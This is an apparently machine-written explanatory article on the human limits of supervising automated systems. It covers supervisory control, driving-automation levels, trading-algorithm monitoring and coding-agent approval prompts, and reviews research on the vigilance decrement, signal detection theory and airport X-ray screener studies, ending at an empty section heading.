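# Human limits on supervising automation: vigilance decrement, takeover time and machine speed

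## What a human supervisor of an automated system has to do

Many machines now run for long stretches without anyone operating them, but a person usually still has to watch them and step in when they fail. Pilots do this with autopilots, control-room staff in power stations, and drivers in cars that steer themselves on motorways. Laws and company rules often hold that person responsible for what the machine does. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have been measuring how well people do this job since the 1940s. Their measurements matter to anyone who writes such rules, because a rule can easily require something nobody could do, and that can be hard to recognize beforehand.

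### Supervisory control

Engineers call this job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by comparison with a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results for the manager. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then, and receives information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing the state of the process, acting, sensing the result and correcting. In a looser sense, the term also covers computers that only process data for display or translate a person's commands into detailed ones. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors closing on their own.

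The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. Small adjustments during monitoring come at short intervals, while lessons change the plans only slowly. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, which is sensible because a person can see that something is wrong well before knowing what it is. Oversight duties, which require a person to watch, check, approve or correct what an automated system does, mostly fall in the middle of the cycle, from monitoring to intervening. The supervisor starts this part at a disadvantage because, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, these systems are complex and partly act on their own, so no supervisor can be aware of everything going on in them at once.

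### A driver, a trader and a programmer

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Automated Driving* (2014), the association's summary, draws a key distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 based on who watches the road.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, the driver always remains responsible for controlling the car and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives and watches the road, and the driver must resume control on receiving a signal called a takeover request. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) adds a practical difference: a Level 3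 car gives an inattentive driver some time to get ready, whereas a Level 2 car may hand control back at once. (A Level 4 car never falls back on the driver at all.)

The level of a driving automation system depends on the role its design assigns to the driver, whatever the driver actually does. A Level 2 car therefore does not become a Level 3 car when its driver stops looking at the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard that defines the levels, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The standard itself, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives the example of someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control but still has the role of driver.

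A trader who runs an algorithm has a similar job. The algorithm sends orders to exchanges without the trader approving each one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the trader in charge to monitor the algorithm's activity in real time, for as long as the firm is sending orders, and look for signs of disorderly trading. Risk-control staff who do not answer to the trader must also monitor it. The firm's monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible" after that. For emergencies, the firm must also have kill functionality, the power to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

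The third supervisor is a programmer working with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a long series of actions such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can stop before an action and show a prompt, which the user approves or refuses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Many users had already stopped making these decisions. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give the agent even more freedom, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

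In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that an automated classifier checks each action. The user mainly hears about an action when the classifier blocks it and the agent cannot find a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The user's job has changed from approving every action to answering occasional requests, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

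### Four duties

A human supervisor of an automated system has to keep watching, notice a failure, intervene in time, and review each decision. Rules and job descriptions tend not to distinguish these four duties.

A supervisor has to keep watch and notice when something happens. The Level 2 driver and the trader must keep watch the whole time, though for most of it nothing happens, and a person can keep watch without noticing what does. Under the rules for Level 2 cars, the car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. It must give warnings if they are not, and bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. But UNECE concedes that the monitoring equipment cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. People also tend to detect fewer occasional signals as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

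A supervisor also has to intervene in time. The driver of a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road while the system is driving, but must take over promptly when the system requests it. A trader may notice a runaway algorithm at the first alert and still cancel its orders too late to prevent the damage.

A supervisor who must approve each of an agent's actions is also limited by review capacity, the number of decisions a person can examine properly in the time available. Any one action may be easy to judge, and the supervisor may be able to consider it for as long as the agent can be paused. But the average time available for each approval falls from a minute at sixty approvals an hour to six seconds at six hundred.

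### From failure to remedy

Between a failure and its remedy lie six events. The failure begins; it becomes visible to the supervisor; the supervisor notices it, understands it, and acts on it; and the action takes effect. Each step uses up time, and the supervisor can prevent the harm only if

time to become visible + time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time to take effect ≤ time available

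where the time available runs from the start of the failure to the moment of harm.

Suppose a car on automatic steering starts to drift towards a barrier and will hit it in 5 seconds (the figures are invented). The drift takes 1.5 seconds to grow large enough to see. The driver takes 1 second to notice it, half a second to realise that the car is not just correcting its position in the lane, and half a second to turn the wheel. The car then needs 1 second to straighten out. The total is 4.5 seconds, so the car misses the barrier. If a driver with the same reflexes is glancing at the dashboard and notices the drift one second later, the total is 5.5 seconds and the car hits the barrier.

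The driver accounts for only part of this total. Takeover time, which researchers measure from a takeover request or critical event to the first braking, steering or button press, is 2 seconds in the first version of the example. The time budget, from when the hazard becomes visible to when action comes too late, is 2.5 seconds, because the car's drift can't be seen for the first 1.5 seconds and the car needs the last second to respond. The trader is in a similar position, because the European rule allows the monitoring software up to five seconds to raise an alert, and an algorithm can keep sending orders during that time.

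Nuclear safety analysts have turned the same comparison into a calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method for estimating how often operators will fail at a task, and it divides the human part of the chain into detection, understanding, decision-making and carrying out the action, plus coordination where several teams are involved. A task fails if any step that it needs fails. But operators can also get every step right and finish too late, so the method has two probabilities: Pc, for errors in the steps themselves, and Pt, for the time required exceeding the time available. The overall probability of failure is

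1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

With a hypothetical Pc of 1 percent and Pt of 5 percent, this comes to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or just under 6 percent, most of it due to having too little time.

Pt is a probability because the time a crew needs and the time it has both vary. A crew that needs four minutes on average and has five on average will still sometimes be too late, because it is slower than usual or the fault develops faster. Good figures for Pt are hard to get. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has funded work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on how to determine it, including a small exercise in gathering expert judgement.

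The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guidance on what plant operators must do by hand after a fire distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions, a distinction that is useful well outside power stations. An action is feasible if a crew has demonstrated that it can diagnose the need for the action and complete it in the time available. To be reliable, the action must be one that any crew could repeat successfully at any time, so there must be enough extra time for difficulties the demonstration left out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or a slower crew. One exercise for the Commission suggested allowing twice the demonstrated time, but the guidance gives that figure as an illustration, and analysts may justify another.

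### Measuring whether people notice

Researchers measure noticing by both the hit rate, which is the share of real signals that an observer reports, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports. They need both because an observer who reports everything would have a hit rate of 100 percent.

Signal detection theory uses the hit rate and the false alarm rate together to measure an observer's sensitivity and response criterion. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells real faults from harmless events, such as a flicker on the screen. Faults give more evidence of a problem on average, but some flickers look worse than some faults. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting a fault. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that the hit rate can fall because of lower sensitivity or a stricter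 criterion, and that the false alarm rate shows which one changed, because it rises when sensitivity drops and falls when the criterion becomes stricter.

The invented numbers below show an observer at the start of a watch and two ways the same observer might have changed by the end.

| Observer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
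| Later, discriminating worse | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, reporting less readily | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from faults and the evidence from flickers follow two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. For the observer at the start, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. The criterion c is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is zero when the observer draws the line midway between the curves and positive when the observer requires more evidence than that.

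In 1,000 events of which 20 are real faults, the two later observers each find 14 faults and miss 6. The one who discriminates worse also raises 294 false alarms, while the one who reports less readily raises about 20. They probably need different help. Instructions and rewards can shift an observer's criterion for reporting, but encouragement to report more will do little for someone who can no longer tell faults from other events.

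If observers raise almost no false alarms at the start of a long watch, the false alarm rate has no room to fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that the method then cannot distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Tasks with rare signals, which are most like real supervision, tend to produce such low rates.

### "Ought implies can"

Under the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. This rules out a duty to stop an event that is over before anyone could perceive it. Most oversight duties are harder to judge because the answer depends on what "can" means. For example, a driver might have a duty to catch every steering failure but only a 90 percent chance of catching any given one. The driver can catch the next failure in the ordinary sense of "can", but the chance of catching ten in a row is about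 35 percent if each is independent. The driver is therefore able to do what is required if "can" means being able to succeed on a given occasion, but not if it means being able to succeed as often as the duty requires.

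## How detection declines during a long watch

The driver in that last example had the same 90 percent chance of catching every failure. People on a long watch usually get worse. If the chance starts at 90 percent and drops by two points with each failure, to 72 percent for the tenth, the chance of catching all ten is about 12 percent instead of 35. (These figures are invented too.)

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection rate during a watch, so a low hit rate alone does not count as one. An observer who reports 60 percent of faults in both the first and last half hours performs poorly but shows no decrement. If another observer's rate falls from 95 to 80 percent, that is a clear decrement, even though this observer still finds more faults than the first.

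Sleepiness is related to the vigilance decrement but distinct from it. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, separate vigilance, which is directed at particular signals, from arousal, which is how awake the body is in general. Sleep researchers have their own test, in which people press a key whenever a timer starts, and a response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse. Lost sleep has a large effect on performance in this test. Sleep loss and alcohol speed up the vigilance decrement, according to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research. But the decrement sometimes begins within five minutes of starting work, which is probably too early for drowsiness to be the cause.

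The decline in detection also differs from general exhaustion. Even Helton and Russell (2015), who defend the theory that watching uses up mental resources, mean the specific resources that the task needs, not a general supply of willpower. In the first experiments, one of the remedies that worked was a telephone call, which would be unlikely to relieve general exhaustion.

Some other animals also show the decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which the share of targets that jumping spiders detected fell from about 57 percent to about 40 percent in about twelve minutes, while the share for human observers fell from about 80 percent to 70. Dolphins, however, kept detecting a target tone for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

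### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He studied the operators' working conditions and then, as Hemmerich and colleagues recount, reproduced the main features in a laboratory. For two hours, observers watched a thin line move like a clock hand round a plain white background, and they had to report its occasional double jumps. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

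Other laboratories soon found similar curves. In 1963 Jerison and Pickett compared three of them, all from watches with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to slightly above 50, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. McCormack found in 1958 that people also responded more slowly as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on.

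Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, and telling observers how well they were doing each reduced or removed it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This is a problem for anyone who writes oversight duties, because an instruction to stay alert is the easiest safeguard to add and often the only one.

Short interruptions can reduce the decline. In 1958, Jenkins had people watch a version of Mackworth's clock while pressing buttons in response to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. McCormack found that a longer interruption restored response times more than a shorter one.

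### Sensitivity or readiness to report

Mackworth's counts of detections could not show whether sensitivity or the response criterion had changed. Psychologists began to argue about this in 1961, when Donald Broadbent told a symposium on vigilance that he strongly suspected the criterion. The first two experiments to test the idea, both published in 1963, had opposite results. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, but their observers' hit rate did not fall, so the experiment had not produced the decrement they were trying to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity fell.

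In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, looked for a pattern in the existing studies. Observers almost always became stricter about reporting a signal as time passed, and this often accounted for the whole fall in detections. Sensitivity declined much less often, and where the loss was statistically significant, it was about 20 percent.

Raja Parasuraman thought he could predict when sensitivity would fall. He and Davies sorted vigilance tasks by the sense they used, the number of sources to watch, the event rate and the kind of comparison the observer had to make. The event rate is how often the observer has to judge something, whether or not it is a signal. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the observer has to compare what is present with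 a remembered standard, as when both lights dim together. Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, meaning at least one event about every two and a half seconds, and not always then.

Parasuraman tested vigilance with sounds, in three blocks of 15 minutes. Some people listened to bursts of noise for one that contained a tone (a simultaneous task), and others listened to a series of tones for one that was slightly louder (a successive task). Each task was run at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute, which made four groups. Hit rates and false alarm rates fell in all four, as happens when people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, but sensitivity fell only in the group listening for louder tones at the fast rate. Parasuraman attributed this to the burden on memory. Klein and Feltmate are not sure that he was right, because the louder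 tones were also very similar to the ordinary ones, and the brain may respond less and less to a repeated sound.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

See and colleagues published a much larger survey in 1995. They combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions between them, and calculated for each condition

effect size = (sensitivity in the first period − sensitivity in the last period) / √(mean square error for the effect of time)

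The denominator measures how much people's scores vary for reasons other than the passage of time. An effect size of 1 therefore means sensitivity fell by as much as this background variation, and a negative value means it rose. The median was 0.55, but a few conditions with very large effects, including one near 5, raised the mean to 0.73. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, so See and colleagues concluded that the loss was far more widespread than Parasuraman's rule allowed.

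Event rate and task type still mattered, but their effects depended on whether people were judging physical features such as brightness or symbols such as digits, a distinction Parasuraman had left out. The table gives the effect sizes that See and colleagues' regression predicted for event rates from 5 to 60 a minute.

| Comparison | Judging physical features | Judging symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Modest decrease | Rises from near 0 to about 0.5 |
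| Successive | Rises from near 0 to about 1.0 | Modest decrease |

A person who compares brightness with a remembered standard once a second loses the most sensitivity during a long watch, while someone who does this five times a minute should lose hardly any. This suggests that an overseer's ability to detect signals depends on the pace of the display as well as the length of the shift.

The meta-analysis covered only studies that reported sensitivity, and it measured only the change in sensitivity, so it cannot show how much of the fall in detections came from a stricter criterion. It also depends on the original studies having measured sensitivity correctly, and critics later criticized it on this point.

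### The argument over false alarms

Skinner and Giesbrecht's warning about observers who raise almost no false alarms applies to many of these experiments. In an invented example, an observer sees 100 non-signals in each block of a watch and never raises a false alarm, while the hit rate falls from 90 percent to 80. The formula for d′ does not work with a rate of zero, so researchers usually substitute a small number. If they substitute 1 percent, d′ falls from 3.6 to 3.2. But the observer may have become stricter about reporting signals without becoming less sensitive to them. The underlying false alarm rate would then have fallen too, perhaps from 1 percent to 0.3, and 100 non-signals are too few to reveal such a change.

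Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the reported loss of sensitivity might actually be a shift to a stricter criterion. To show how this could happen, they asked people to press a key when a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. The second group also saw occasional lures, animals without four legs, as often as they saw targets. Lures produce more false alarms, which leaves room for the false-alarm rate to fall. Sensitivity calculated from all the responses declined in both groups. When the researchers compared only targets with lures in the second group, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity held steady.

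Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017), replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the literature and used an unsuitable task. They pointed to See and colleagues' results, and to physiological studies in which blood flow in the brain slows during a watch, more so in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. They also argued that a lack of false alarms distorts estimates of both the criterion and sensitivity, since both are calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. This is true, but it helps their case less than it might seem, because if neither estimate is reliable, the older experiments can't establish a loss of sensitivity or rule one out. Thomson and colleagues had already said something similar.

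Later work partly supports the critics. Luna and colleagues found in 2021 that sensitivity declined only among people whose false alarm rate was close to zero from the start. Simulations by McCarley and colleagues in the same year showed that A′, a common alternative to d′, falls whenever an observer moves away from a neutral criterion, even if true sensitivity stays the same. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss can be an artefact of this kind, but they think it is unwarranted to conclude that no kind of watch causes a real loss of sensitivity.

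### Lapses of attention

Both sides in that exchange mainly argued about how observers judge what they see. Observers may also stop attending altogether for a few seconds, as Jerison and Pickett had suggested in 1963, because they look away, doze off or think about something else. Lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, which in the usual calculations can look like a stricter criterion together with lower sensitivity. Hit and false-alarm rates alone are therefore not enough to separate lapses from changes in criterion and sensitivity.

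The way round this is to vary the strength of the signal. Suppose that the observer has to report when the gap between two dots is wider than a certain limit. An observer who has become stricter will miss gaps slightly over the limit but still report very wide ones. One who has lost sensitivity will confuse gaps on either side of the limit more often. During a lapse, the observer can miss even the widest gap. Researchers plot the share of "yes" answers against the width of the gap, which gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses pull down its upper end. (The lower end shows how often people guess "yes" when they have not been attending.)

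McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves from the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults. They found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. An online replication with 129 people gave a different result for sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first four minutes with the last four. On a standard scale from "anecdotal" to "decisive", their evidence was decisive for more lapses, strong for a stricter criterion and only anecdotal for lower sensitivity.

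The same research group has since run a larger experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). In it, 356 people judged the gap between two small marks 40 times a minute, against moving visual noise. The researchers chose the pace and the noise to make the task demanding, which should have favoured a loss of sensitivity. The criterion became stricter and lapses increased, but this time they found decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had apparently found such a loss, and traced that result to a fault in the statistical model.

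In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In most vigilance tasks, people respond only when they see a signal, so researchers cannot distinguish deciding that there was no signal from failing to decide. Skinner and colleagues had people judge whether each image in a stream had stayed on the screen for a short or a long time. One image in ten was long. Over the session, people reported fewer long images, both correctly and incorrectly, but their sensitivity did not change. They also failed more often to respond, but this was not the main reason for the change in criterion.

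Loss of sensitivity now looks like the least common of the three causes, at least in tasks like these. This is not fully settled, because most of the psychometric-curve studies come from one group and use much the same display. The cause matters for oversight because an observer who has become stricter can still see a fault but is less willing to call it a fault, whereas an observer in a lapse will miss even an obvious one.

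A simple explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. In 1978, Craig reviewed 30 published studies and found that observers tended to report too many signals at first, then cut back until their reports roughly matched the true number. If this explanation is right, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment to experience and has little to do with failing attention, though observers still miss more signals.

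### Watching numbers instead of flashes

Most of these experiments used faint or brief images and sounds. People who supervise automation more often read numbers and messages, and studies with such material have given very inconsistent results. In a 1984 experiment by Warm and colleagues, people watching pairs of digits detected fewer signals over time when a simple rule defined the signal, but more when the rule was complicated.

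Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, gave 180 people a task more like real control-room work. Every second and a half they saw four three-digit numbers, presented as readings of server activity, and judged whether the four together indicated an attack. One set in five did. Over twelve minutes, the share of attacks they detected fell by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change.

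Although the hit rate held steady, the estimated share of time spent in lapses rose from 5 percent to 7, and during lapses people became less likely to guess that there was an attack. Multiplying the share of time in lapses by the chance of not guessing an attack during one gives the share of attacks missed through inattention alone, which roughly doubled from 1.5 percent to 3. Meanwhile, people got better at estimating the average of the four numbers, which partly made up for the lapses. Twelve minutes is a short watch, and nobody knows whether the improvement would continue for as long as the lapses did. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who monitors a screen of figures will follow Mackworth's curve.

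### Explanations, and what they predict

Psychologists have offered many explanations of the decrement, and most current ones fall into three groups. The groups differ on whether the observer has lost the ability to attend or is attending to something else.

According to the depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the brain can replace them. Hemmerich and colleagues note in the theory's favour that more demanding tasks produce larger decrements.

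Theories of under-stimulation start from the opposite assumption, that watching demands too little. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* summarises the view that people then begin to respond automatically and their minds drift. Mind wandering does increase during a watch, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* links it to declining performance in two studies of 730 people. This is a correlation, though, and people who notice that they are doing badly may be more likely to report that their minds had wandered.

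According to shifting-effort theories, attention takes effort but does not run out. One version attributes the decrement to observers weighing the benefit of watching a dull display against that of thinking about something else, with watching seeming less worthwhile as time passes. In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) propose instead that the total amount of attention stays constant but the observer's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to private thoughts.

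| Explanation | Rest | Pay | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restores detection, and works better than anything else | Raises detection throughout, but the decline is just as steep | Slows the decline if it makes the task less demanding |
| Under-stimulation | Helps, but so should any interruption | Helps if it keeps the mind on the task | Little help, since a familiar task is easier to do without thinking |
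| Shifting effort | Helps, but is not essential | Slows the decline or removes it | Little help, unless people learn to notice when they are slipping |

The column on practice is partly inference, because the theorists have had less to say about it.

Breaks help, but this does not separate the theories very well because they all predict it. Mackworth's telephone call is more informative because answering a telephone is hardly rest, although a defender of depletion can reply that the call rested whatever watching the clock was using up.

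Rewards are a better test of whether detection declines because people lose capacity or because their priorities change. If mental resources had run out, a reward should not restore them. Several experiments have found that people keep watch better when a reward depends on how well they do. More recent studies by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues found that greater motivation and interest reduced the decline itself, along with the growth in mind wandering and in attention to other media. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, take these findings as evidence for changing priorities and against a loss of capacity. Smilek was one of the critics in the 2016 dispute.

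Practice can improve detection without preventing the decline. Soldiers who received feedback while training to detect improvised bombs did better on a later test without feedback than soldiers who had received none in training, but their detection still fell during the test.

### Three experiments on feedback

One of Mackworth's successful remedies was to tell people how they were doing, which offers another test of the depletion theory. Seeing a score might lead people to try harder from the start, but it should not restore the mental resources that the theory says they use up. To test this, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) compared people who received a score with people who did not.

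In one experiment, 595 students watched for a zero among D's and backward D's, each shown for a twenty-fifth of a second. The nine-minute task had five blocks. Everyone had a ten-second pause between blocks, during which about half the students saw their accuracy for the block just finished. Sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations from the first block to the last among students who saw no score, but hardly changed among those who did, partly because their sensitivity jumped after the first score. From the second block onwards, it declined in both groups, by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In a second experiment, with 99 students and twice as many blocks, sensitivity also declined much less with feedback (0.40 against 1.09).

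The third experiment found no effect of feedback. Of its 281 students, some received scores throughout, some for the first half only and some never, but sensitivity fell by about the same amount in all three groups. These students came from a more selective university and did better on the watch and on tests of reasoning. Robison and colleagues reanalyzed their data and found that feedback had helped people with low reasoning scores most and people with high scores very little. They had not planned this analysis, and the universities may have differed in other ways, so the finding needs a proper test.

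They think feedback works by showing people that their performance is slipping when they would not otherwise have noticed. Motivation seems a less likely reason, because in the third experiment people's ratings of their own motivation dropped equally with and without feedback. This is weak evidence, though, since feedback did not improve their performance either. Their explanation fits less well with an older finding that false feedback, which is unrelated to how well the person is doing, also improves vigilance. False feedback could hardly correct people's view of their own performance, though it might still make them think about it.

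The standard measures in these experiments also do not show what feedback preserved. Robison and colleagues found changes in both sensitivity and criterion, but because every target was equally faint, they could not count lapses separately. Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may have been lapses of attention.

Resource depletion remains a possible explanation. Resources may run down but impair performance only below a certain level, and feedback may lead people to commit enough of what remains to stay above that level. Robison and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it with tasks that should use up resources at different rates. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task, and Lupiáñez and colleagues largely agree.

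Many observers whose detection has fallen seem able to attend but unable to keep their attention on the task by resolve alone. They need something from outside, such as a break, a reward or a score. A simple inability to attend is unlikely, because observers in the experiments recover quickly and for many different reasons. The evidence also does not support the conclusion that they are choosing not to attend, since Mackworth's observers did no better when urged and people often fail to notice their own decline.

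Feedback is also much easier to provide in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows which signals the observer has missed. The supervisor of a real system may never learn of a missed fault unless it causes an accident, so scoring the supervisor would require planting test signals. Laboratory signals are also very frequent. Robison and colleagues' students saw a target about every six seconds, and even the watches that Jerison and Pickett compared had one every two minutes.

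## Whether the decline appears in real inspection work

Airport X-ray systems test screeners by adding pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of ordinary passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners spot them. Screeners are trained professionals who know that missing a real weapon could lead to deaths, so these records are a good place to look for the decline that Mackworth found in the laboratory.

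### The 20-minute rule

European aviation security rules limit continuous screening on the assumption that screeners get worse with time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stop reviewing them for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption, so someone at a quiet checkpoint may stay at the screen for longer.

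The limit on how long airport screeners inspect X-ray images at a time does not seem to come from studies of baggage screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, trace it to vigilance experiments, but their only source is an airport security expert. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, could not determine the origin of the 30-minute limit that American screeners worked under. Airports would like longer sessions, which would make staffing easier.

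### How inserted threats work

In threat image projection, software superimposes a stored X-ray image of a threat on the image of a randomly chosen real bag. After the screener marks the threat or passes the bag, a message reports the hit or miss. Airports do this partly because people are more likely to miss targets when they are very rare, and partly to measure each screener's hit rate.

The records do not provide a false alarm rate because they show that a screener sent a bag to be searched by hand, but not whether the bag contained a forbidden item such as a bottle of water. Buser and colleagues had to use the reject rate instead, which is the share of all bags sent for a search. We therefore cannot tell from the records whether a fall in hits reflects a change in criterion or a loss of sensitivity.

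### Four months at one airport

To test the 20-minute limit, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to a study group, who could work for up to 60 minutes at a stretch, or a control group, who kept to about 20. They analysed the 22 people in the study group and 19 in the control group who had completed at least eight sessions. All the screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint and had up to 20 seconds for each image. Over four months they examined 436,512 images. About one image in 45 contained an inserted threat, so a screener saw one roughly every six minutes.

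Overall, the study and control groups had almost the same hit rate, at 85.5 and 85.7 percent. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when the load (the number of images examined per minute) was low or average, but fell when it was high. The statistical model's coefficients imply that, at high load, the hit rate fell from about 87 percent fairly early in the session (one standard deviation before the average time) to about 81 percent fairly late (one standard deviation after it). Only about 15 percent of images at this airport were examined under high load. Whatever the load, screeners worked faster and rejected slightly fewer bags as the session went on.

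Screeners in the study group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so images from the last part of the hour came more often from people who still felt able to continue. This may not have mattered much, since screeners recorded only 129 of 1,170 sessions as ending by their own choice. Still, the study supports letting people stop when they are tired more than it supports a compulsory hour. Fifteen of the screeners answered a survey afterwards. On average, they said the work became difficult after 39 minutes and the ideal session would last 32. Buser and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results.

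Meuter and Lacherez had found a similar effect of load in 2016, using an airport's records of sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 after 20 minutes and 87 after 30, but it did not fall when they worked more slowly. At the higher rate, the share of threats missed therefore roughly doubled in half an hour, mostly after the twentieth minute, which gives some support to the European limit at busy checkpoints. But 5.4 images a minute can't be a general threshold, because the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study averaged about seven, judging by the totals, and their hit rate fell only when they worked much faster than that.

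Detection also declines slightly within the 20 minutes. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 images with inserted threats, seen by 1,482 screeners in sessions of no more than 25 minutes. The hit rate fell by about a third of a percentage point for each standard deviation of time worked, and slightly faster at high load. Working in a quiet room instead of at the checkpoint raised the hit rate by 1.1 points but did not slow the decline. In both studies, differences between screeners mattered much more than time on the task, so an airport would probably gain more from better selection and training than from shorter sessions.

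### Longer tests

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) describes a simulation in which screeners examined cabin baggage for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other took no breaks. Performance did not fall in either group, although the group without breaks reported more distress.

Four hours without a break seems to be too long. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) examined data from 66 working screeners who looked for threats in simulated images for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Their hit rate was significantly lower in the third and fourth hours than in the first. False alarms also fell, while sensitivity did not change, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a threat. The screeners also spent less time searching each image. This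 may explain part of the change, because someone who stops searching sooner will find fewer weapons and fewer harmless objects that look like weapons. The data were grouped by hour, which would hide any decline within the first 30 minutes.

### A million mammograms

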